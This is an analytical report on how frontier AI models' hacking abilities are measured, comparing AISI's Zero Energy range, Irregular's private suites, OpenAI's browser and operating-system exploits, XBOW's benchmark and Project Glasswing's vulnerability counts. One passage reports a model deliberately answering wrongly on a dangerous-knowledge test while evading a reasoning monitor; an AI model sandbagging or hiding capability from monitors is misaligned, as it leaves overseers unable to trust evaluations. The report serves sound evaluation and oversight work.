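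AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out how someone might attack it and planned defences accordingly.

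Leaving out a planted route makes failures harder to interpret, because the evaluator can't be sure the network is breakable, but it makes successes more informative, because the model must have found a way in that the designers missed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

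| Model | Completed | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI left that run out, which is reasonable if the problem really had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would only lower the score to 11 of 12.

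GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. News headlines led with that time, but the median run is a better guide to what an attacker should expect. It took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

Small samples matter less when the results are this lopsided. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 76% or more, and 11 in 11 with 74% or more. The reports don't give Sol's number of attempts, but even if it had only three, all three failures would be Sol's less than 1% of the time by chance if Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally capable.

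Completion rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, so by this measure Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other model. Both cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so it was cheaper mainly because it was faster.

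The long runs also show how much a time limit could have changed the result. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, but at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12. The older model would have looked much less capable, even though it could solve the range every time if left to continue.

According to Constantin, AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This probably reflects greater ability, but the tighter internet controls may have contributed, since an agent that can't download a tool has more reason to build one.

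### How far the Zero Energy result extends

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. It also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The released version may not have exactly the same ability, given the changes in Mythos Preview's scores.

A set-up error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The more of the attack the error let the model skip, the more it weakens the result.

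Real companies also make configuration mistakes, so a network with an accidental weakness can still be realistic. But the NCSC reviewed a design without this mistake, and the runs don't measure how often the model would have succeeded against that design. If Sol's runs had the same error, it can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. AISI could find out how the models perform on the intended network by fixing the error and running them again.

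The most important difference from a real attack is probably that no security team was watching for intruders and trying to remove them, even on Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. RAND argues that tests of AI hacking should include active defenders. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response.

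A perfect score on an undefended network can't simply be carried over to a defended one, where speed would matter much more. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and stopping the attack. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would have about a 20% chance of finishing, while one lasting 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance. Two models that both solved Zero Energy every time could then have very different success rates. The 10% is invented, and an agent that knew someone was watching might work more slowly and quietly, or fail for other reasons.

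The lack of defenders also helps explain how AISI's result can be consistent with Irregular's September statement that it had seen no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. News reports call Zero Energy "hardened" because it follows many good security practices, but Irregular may have meant something stricter. AISI's result still makes it harder to argue that the model can succeed only against weak systems.

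The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that the progress of frontier models changes the risks they face. The NCSC's expertise gives its view weight, but it helped AISI design the test, so its view is not an independent check on the test. AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. AISI's agreement is more useful than another test by OpenAI would have been, because OpenAI developed the models.

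So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it says it expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, results from the range can't show whether the Astra models are ahead of the latest Claude models or several developers reached this level at about the same time.

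## Confidential test suites and expert-led attacks on real software

About three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, Irregular tested two of the same models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on its private suites. OpenAI's in-house experts also directed Astra in attacks on a widely used browser and operating system. Both teams saw Astra break into real software through previously unreported flaws. The teams disagree about whether it can defeat the best-protected targets, and most of the evidence that could settle the question is confidential.

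### Irregular's three suites

The Atomic Challenges suite has 22 short, well-defined tasks in three areas: attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection.

CyScenarioBench has ten longer attacks. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the method, the firm studies a real cyberattack, maps the decisions the attackers faced and builds a new environment with a similar structure. The environments can include simulated employees for the agent to deceive and monitoring tools that respond to its actions. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce a real company's defences and people, and that the suite doesn't yet properly test several agents working together.

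FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real systems, including phones, databases and browsers. Each has a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file or keeping access to a phone after it restarts. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can get only by reaching the objective. Many challenges use the current version of the software. Others use an old version with a known vulnerability and leave the agent to work out the exploit, so solving a challenge doesn't always mean finding a zero-day. Irregular has labeled the two kinds separately, but it hasn't published how many of Astra's successes were of each.

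Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular predicts its difficulty from factors such as how complex the system is, how strong its defences are and how closely security researchers have already examined it. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
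| FrontierCyber, Easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
| Atomic, evasion | 52% | 51% |

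Chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap on FrontierCyber. If the challenges were a random sample of similar ones, Astra's result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 45%, and Sol's with about 11% to 20%.

The difficulty bands are less convincing. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. The predictions behind the bands evidently miss much of what makes a target difficult for these models. Irregular warns that any single prediction may be wrong and recommends reading the results across the whole suite.

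That advice matters most for the Elite band, which has only seven challenges. If Astra had the same 39% chance on each as on a Hard challenge, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so the Elite challenges are probably harder for it. But a model with a 20% chance on each would fail all seven about 21% of the time, so seven failures can't rule out a success rate high enough to worry the owner of an Elite target.

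Irregular states that Astra and Sol were tested on the same version of FrontierCyber but doesn't give the dates of the runs, although its own rules require them. If the runs were a few months apart, the model tested later could have had an advantage, but that seems unlikely to explain a lead of 52 challenges.

### How the choice of task changes the gap

Astra appears modestly better than Sol in the Atomic scores, where it leads by 6 percentage points on network attacks, 15 on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 1 on evasion. Its lead is 32 points on CyScenarioBench and wider still on Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets that resemble software in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on ten of the targets and Sol on one.

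Saturation is part of the explanation. Sol had already scored 94% on the short network tasks, so Astra could not have beaten it by more than 6 points. That score is also weak evidence of whether Sol can attack a whole network, since Sol never completed Zero Energy.

Small chances of failure also add up over a long attack. An agent with a 94% chance of completing each task and no retries would complete 50 in a row only about 5% of the time. But agents can usually retry, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

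The short tasks also leave out some of the work, because whoever writes one has already decided what the agent should attack and what it should achieve. On a whole network, the agent has to work that out itself, keep track of which passwords open which machines, and notice when a plan has failed. Irregular says models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix problems caused by their own earlier actions.

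CyScenarioBench tests some of this, and Astra improved on Sol there by solving more scenarios and solving them more reliably. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. Over the scenarios each model solved, Astra averaged about 66% and Sol averaged 45%. Astra's average over all ten was 59%. When Irregular first announced a suite of scenarios, apparently this one, no model it had tested could solve any of them.

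The evasion scores did not improve. Astra averaged 100% in the other two Atomic areas, meaning it solved every task there on every try, so the two Atomic tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. Hacking ability should therefore not be treated as one quantity. A model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden, and an attacker on a monitored network needs both. However, the evasion score comes from only some of the 22 tasks, and Irregular hasn't published how many.

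### OpenAI's test on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do over a long period without a human expert steering it. In ordinary AI-assisted security research, a person suggests where to look and stops the agent from wasting time on dead ends. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give the agent either kind of help.

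Astra received a goal, the target's source code, compiled copies and common analysis tools. It ran in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem in parallel.

The browser attack succeeded after 29 hours. Astra had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain a compromised web page. The experts then realised that the build they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the official stable release, the version ordinary people use. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it did so after another 12 hours.

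If Astra had started with the official release, it might have taken a more direct route or got stuck on defences that the first build let it postpone, so the 41-hour total is not an estimate of how long it would have needed. The experts also made one important decision, to send Astra back with a corrected target, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that they gave it any technical ideas when they did so.

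On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. An attacker would need some access to the computer before using such an exploit. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes a chain of several vulnerabilities, while its system card says that Astra found several and used one. A chain would make the exploit more impressive, since it usually takes more work, but Astra gained full control of the machine in both accounts.

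OpenAI relied partly on these attacks when it rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability.

### The disagreement over hardened targets

In September, Irregular reported no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two teams' test conditions differ in several ways, and Irregular has not disclosed all of its own.

| Condition | OpenAI's expert-led test | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both unnamed | Real software and devices; which of them counted as fully hardened is undisclosed |
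| Meaning of "hardened" | For the browser, the official stable release; for the operating system, a "hardened configuration" with details withheld | Undisclosed |
| Time | 29 hours plus 12 for the browser; under 12 for the operating system | Undisclosed |
| Subagents | Up to 64 | Undisclosed |
| Source code | Supplied | Undisclosed |
| Internet | Web access | No public internet |
| Token budget | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
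| Number of attempts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Differences in time and the number of subagents could explain the whole disagreement. If all 64 subagents ran throughout, the browser attack would have taken up to 2,624 agent-hours, more than a person works in a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some subagents may have been idle part of the time. But if Irregular gave one agent a few hours per challenge, it would almost certainly have recorded the same attack as a failure.

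The teams may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's experts misjudged the first browser build, and if they had stopped after 29 hours, OpenAI would have had a success against a target that many people wouldn't call hardened. Irregular's standard may be stricter than OpenAI's, for instance by requiring protections beyond those in the official release, but outsiders can't tell because Irregular doesn't define the term. The seven Elite challenges may include the fully hardened targets, but Irregular doesn't say that the two groups are the same.

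The two browser results are the most closely comparable. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, however, and notes that a complete attack would also have to escape it. OpenAI says Astra's exploit did escape the sandbox in an official browser release. Astra therefore achieved less in Irregular's challenge than in the attack OpenAI describes, but the results don't conflict, because the challenge had no sandbox to escape and the two may involve different browsers.

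The teams largely agree about all but the best-protected targets. Astra broke into a widely deployed open-source database that Irregular had set up, using a new flaw that was still present in the latest release. On an up-to-date phone, it changed text messages through an app that had permission only to read them. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Even if Astra failed to break into a hardened browser, that is little reason to think an ordinary database is safe.

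Irregular could most simply settle the rest by repeating OpenAI's browser test with the same 64 subagents, source code and time. If Astra succeeded, the different test conditions would explain most of the disagreement. If it failed several times, OpenAI's success would look much less repeatable.

### One success against many failures

OpenAI's result deserves more weight than Irregular's on whether Astra can break a hardened target at all, because a single verified success is enough to show that it can. A failed attempt doesn't rule this out, since Astra might succeed on another try or with more time.

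Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts on a target. A tester who ran 50 attempts would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in. OpenAI describes its evaluations, including those by outside partners, as a lower bound on what the model might do with better prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold.

Failures are even weaker evidence of inability if the model can hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Testers therefore can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to rule out deliberate failure. Astra was following instructions, though, so the result isn't evidence that it held back in Irregular's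 tests.

All of this depends on the success being real, so someone has to check that the exploit works, that the flaw was unknown, that nobody helped and that the target had its intended defences. The 29-hour result failed the last of these checks. OpenAI's own experts checked the later result, but OpenAI has also reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who have no obvious reason to confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. Once the maintainers release fixes, OpenAI could name the products and let others verify the claim.

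OpenAI showed that Astra can break this browser when given the source code and dozens of subagents. An attacker with only the compiled program, or a much smaller budget, may not be able to do the same.

Two published successes are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, which leaves open whether there were other targets or failed runs. If Astra made only two attempts and both succeeded, its success rate is probably high. If these were the only two successes in 40 attempts, the rate might be about 5%. To estimate how many similar products are at risk, a defender needs the number of attempts as much as the number of successes.

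FrontierCyber is much better for that purpose because it counts failures too. But Irregular picked the targets and aimed for a spread of difficulty, so the 38% isn't the share of the world's software that Astra could break into. It's also unclear whether a solved challenge means success on a single try or on at least one of several.

### What confidentiality protects and hides

Irregular keeps its tasks secret mainly to prevent contamination. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says the firm also avoids overlap between its Atomic tasks and public challenge sets. FrontierCyber has a further reason for secrecy, because its solutions include working attacks on software that is still unpatched.

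Keeping a test suite confidential prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Public benchmarks contained plenty, including graders that rejected valid exploits and flags left where agents could read them. Other researchers found many of these because they could run the tests. There is no reason to think private suites are free of such errors.

A set-up mistake in a private test can even affect people outside the test. Anthropic reported four incidents in cyber evaluations that one partner had built. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. To check for more cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records of runs that an initial scan had flagged, and it found no others as serious. An outside researcher could not have noticed any of this from the published scores alone.

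Testers can keep their tasks secret and still publish their test conditions. Irregular could publish its time limits, token budgets, number of attempts and definition of "fully hardened" without helping anyone train on the tasks or attack the targets. OpenAI withheld the product names and the workings of its exploits but still published the hours spent, the use of subagents and the access to source code. On these points OpenAI, the developer, has been more open than Irregular, the outside tester.

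Irregular reports steady improvement on easy and medium Atomic tasks over 18 months, but the results come from different scaffolds as well as different models, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from the scaffolds.

A second evaluator could address the remaining questions by inspecting the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. A government institute such as AISI would be a natural choice because it already handles dangerous material, though its past work with Irregular would make it less independent than a reviewer with no such history.

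### Access, time and money

Irregular also works with developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an outside cyber evaluation by Irregular among the checks on Reflection's first open-weight model. Like other outside testers, Irregular needs developers' goodwill to get access to unreleased models. Neither its report on Astra nor OpenAI's summary states whether OpenAI paid for the work or could ask for changes before publication, though both facts would be easy to disclose. Payment wouldn't make the scores wrong, but a right to veto publication would matter a great deal, because readers would see only the reports the developer was content to release.

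Time is a more immediate problem. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation.

These limits could easily make a capable model appear to fail. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser success. If a tester allowed that long for one attempt at each of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, running them one after another would take 273 days. To finish in a week, the tester would have to run about 39 challenges at once. With 64 subagents on each, around 2,500 copies of the model would be running at the same time, which a shared and capped connection is unlikely to support.

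Irregular may have had better conditions than most evaluators. It thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing, which it said showed in the depth of the evaluation. By contrast, OpenAI's system card says that AISI had limited time for a different test of Astra, on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and could not complete the part that involved agents.

Cost also limits what outsiders can build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the firm for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, with serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He said the firm would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, 40 tasks would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each task would lose much of its value as soon as the software's maintainers learned of the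 flaw.

One AI company told Canal that its model could find the vulnerabilities itself. That would be cheaper than buying them, but it would fill the benchmark with flaws the model can find, which would probably inflate the model's score. FrontierCyber also avoids buying vulnerabilities, but does so by using current software with no planted flaw.

### XBOW's benchmark

XBOW sells automated security testing of websites and tests models to decide which ones to use in its product. Its private benchmark consists of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. XBOW keeps each application at the vulnerable version and measures how many of the flaws its agents miss. The agents have to demonstrate a working attack, not just report a suspicious line of code.

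*GPT-5.5: Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All* (2026), XBOW's account of its tests in April, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 18% and GPT-5.5 10%. In May, Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 still missed 18%, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, much the same as GPT-5.5.

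The 42% drop in missed vulnerabilities means the share found rose from 82% to about 90%. The number of misses is arguably the right measure for XBOW's customers, since each miss leaves a hole open. The improvement would matter less to an attacker, who needs only one way in.

Which model came out ahead also depended on what XBOW held constant:

| Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same number of actions | Mythos Preview well ahead of Opus 4.6, with a smaller lead over GPT-5.5 |
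| Same amount of text written | Mythos Preview far ahead |
| Same estimated cost | Mythos Preview not the best; GPT-5.5 with more time often the better choice |

The cost comparison relied on Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler left Claude Opus 4.7 out of the comparison by number of actions because it works in many small steps, so a limit of 80 actions would have put it at a disadvantage.

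The developers of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview invited XBOW to use both models early, and XBOW has a clear commercial interest in the conclusions. Ziegler argues that a model needs the right software around it to reach its full potential, and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of XBOW's software. Three weeks later, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) used the benchmark results to announce that GPT-5.5 was now part of the product.

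This interest affects some findings more than others. XBOW uses models from several developers, so it gains little by favouring one of them. It also published unflattering results, such as Mythos Preview's 77.8% accuracy at judging whether a command was safe to run against a customer's website, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The finding that access to the live website mattered more than access to the source code calls for the most caution, because XBOW sells access to live websites. The finding may well be true, but only XBOW can rerun the test.

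The benchmark also shows that a private test can still be contaminated. XBOW keeps its selection of applications secret, but the applications are open-source and people had already found the flaws. Reports and fixes for some of these flaws may well be in the models' training data.

XBOW's tests help in judging how much the source code contributed to OpenAI's browser attack. GPT-5.5 missed so little when it had the source code that XBOW declared that version of the benchmark dead. Web applications are very different from browsers, but the result suggests that source access was a real advantage for Astra and that Irregular should say whether its agents had it. XBOW's tests can't settle the rest of the disagreement, because their targets are ordinary web applications and XBOW's *AI Evaluation* page listed no test of Astra in early December 2026.

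## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

Public benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model finds flaws nobody has pointed out, and in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for that skill that strong models hadn't saturated. Since April, companies have been using frontier models to search software that much of the world relies on. Their findings leave little doubt that AI can find many serious flaws. It is much harder to tell how much any one model contributed, or how much harm an attacker could do with it.

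### Project Glasswing and the surge in reported flaws

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, so that they could fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic itself also ran the model on open-source software.

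Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws partners find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it.

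Epoch AI looked for the effect in public data instead. Software makers and researchers register vulnerabilities in a shared public catalogue as CVEs, and Epoch AI counted the serious ones from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with about 490 in the busiest month before the Mythos announcement. Companies often wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, so some of the flaws counted in July were probably found in the spring.

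The CVE catalogue as a whole also grew quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 new CVEs from all sources between January and 9 November.

### Better models or more searching

The surge coincided with a stronger model, but also with much more spending on searches. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar effort, Daybreak. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to the successor model and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

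Suppose a model finds one serious flaw for every $5,000 of searching. Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million would increase the count from 200 flaws to 2,000 without any improvement in the model. The real increase would be smaller, because the easiest flaws would be found first, but it could still be large. In February, TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reported that Anthropic's team had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software.

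Separating the two causes would require giving an older model the same code, scaffold and budget. Firefox would be a good subject. Its maker, Mozilla, could run Opus 4.6 offline on the last version without fixes for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so its training data can't include fixes that Mozilla published in April. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each report could then decide which flaws were real.

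Mozilla would have to count every real flaw, including new ones, because its existing list contains only flaws that Mythos Preview found. It would also have to decide what "the same budget" means, since equal spending would buy about five times as much text from Opus 4.6 as from the more expensive Mythos Preview. Testing several budgets would be best. If Opus 4.6 caught up at higher budgets, Mythos Preview's main advantage would be cost. If its results levelled off early, as they did on ExploitGym, extra spending on older models could not have produced the same surge.

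### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Mozilla's published figures come closest to this comparison. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla post that links Opus 4.6 to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 and an early version of Mythos Preview to 271 in Firefox 150. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high-severity. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

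The model does not account for all of the twelvefold difference between 22 and 271. Mozilla's engineers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, named two main causes, more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering out noise. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, tried to separate the two effects using the monthly totals. Before the 271, Mozilla fixed about 25 flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when it had Opus 4.6 and the new scaffold. Wiblin concluded that the scaffold and Mythos Preview both looked like large factors.

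That is plausible, but the estimate attributes any gains from improving the scaffold after March to Mythos Preview. April's other 152 fixes were also about seven times the 2025 monthly average. Some of those may have come from AI too, but they suggest Mozilla was searching harder in general. The order of the searches biases the estimate against Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 went first and Mythos Preview could only find what was left.

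Mozilla also wrote that it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Epoch AI summarises Mozilla's view as Mythos Preview being as good as elite researchers, but Mozilla's statement is weaker than that. It could still be true of a model that missed half the bugs an elite researcher would find, as long as such a researcher could have found every bug the model did find.

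Breaking into a browser also takes more than finding flaws in it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes many attempts to escape the browser's sandbox that failed because of a design change Mozilla had made earlier.

### Why curl looked so different

The results for curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, were much less impressive. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan in May that covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, which is slightly harsh because the bug was real.

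Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the tools the project had already used. A large part of the explanation is that those tools had already found many of curl's bugs. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI scanners from several companies had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An older tool can find 80, and a newer one can find the same 80 plus ten more. The newer tool will find 90 flaws if it is run first but only ten if it is run second. Mozilla had also used Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview, but that led to only 22 fixes.

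Firefox is also a far larger program than curl. If it had ten million lines of code, 271 flaws would be about five for every 178,000 lines. That is still more than the one flaw in curl, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between the totals.

The May scan was probably not exhaustive either. Someone outside the curl project ran it, and Stenberg didn't know how much computing it had used. According to VulnCheck, by November curl's maintainers had judged 25 reports from a later batch that Anthropic sent, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities. That is a poor success rate, and each wrong report takes up a maintainer's time, but the batch still produced five more confirmed flaws than the May scan. A newer model, a longer search or newly written code could explain the increase.

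The Firefox and curl reports can therefore both be accurate. The curl report better shows what Mythos Preview adds after other AI tools have searched thoroughly, but most software is in a position closer to Firefox's. Stenberg expects any project that hasn't yet used AI scanners to find a huge number of flaws with Mythos or any of many other models.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, challenged the idea that finding software flaws requires a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

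Fort had already done much of the searching for the models. For the FreeBSD flaw, each model received the one function that contained it, an explanation of where the function's data came from, and a request to look for vulnerabilities. A model searching an operating system has to decide which of many thousands of functions deserve attention. It also has to recognise safe functions, which the small models did badly.

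After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and the corrected code.

In a large program, false alarms like these would make the real flaws hard to find. Suppose 100,000 functions contain ten flaws. A model that catches every flaw but wrongly flags two-thirds of the safe functions would produce almost 67,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because corrected functions look more like flawed ones than most code does. But even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten real flaws.

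Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't cover searching a whole codebase. He argues that a good scaffold can choose the code and check the answers, so cheap models can do much of the work in between. AISLE's record supports part of this argument better than the test does. Before Glasswing began, its system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and five in curl. AISLE used models from several developers and says its best results came from models that weren't Anthropic's.

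It was evidently possible to find real vulnerabilities without Mythos Preview. But the record doesn't show that small models were enough. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguishes AISLE's real discoveries from its "toy experiments" with tiny models. AISLE has also used public CVE credits to argue that its system rivals Mythos. That comparison has the same weakness as the Glasswing totals, because AISLE had been searching since mid-2025 and the two companies' budgets may have been very different.

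### Found, confirmed and fixed

The number of discoveries depends heavily on the date of the count. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

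Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but the rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious. The firms count a flaw as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. This helps explain why Anthropic reports 94.2% while curl rejected most of the reports it judged.

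Some flaws appear more than once among the candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its detailed ledger as duplicates. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a match with another of its own findings, so the duplicates are better evidence that the total is too high.

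Claude's severity ratings also need to be discounted. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Epoch AI's totals should be less affected because they use ratings from the public catalogue.

VulnCheck, where Garrity works, counts only 217 fixes. Using its figures, Poireault reports that 4,866 findings had reached maintainers without being marked as fixed. Cornelißen checked these numbers against the dashboard, which counts 629 patches, and explains the difference. VulnCheck relies on a status label in the ledger, while the dashboard counts every patch maintainers have released, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The dashboard is the better measure of how many vulnerabilities maintainers have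 fixed, and by its count about 4,460 reports still have no patch.

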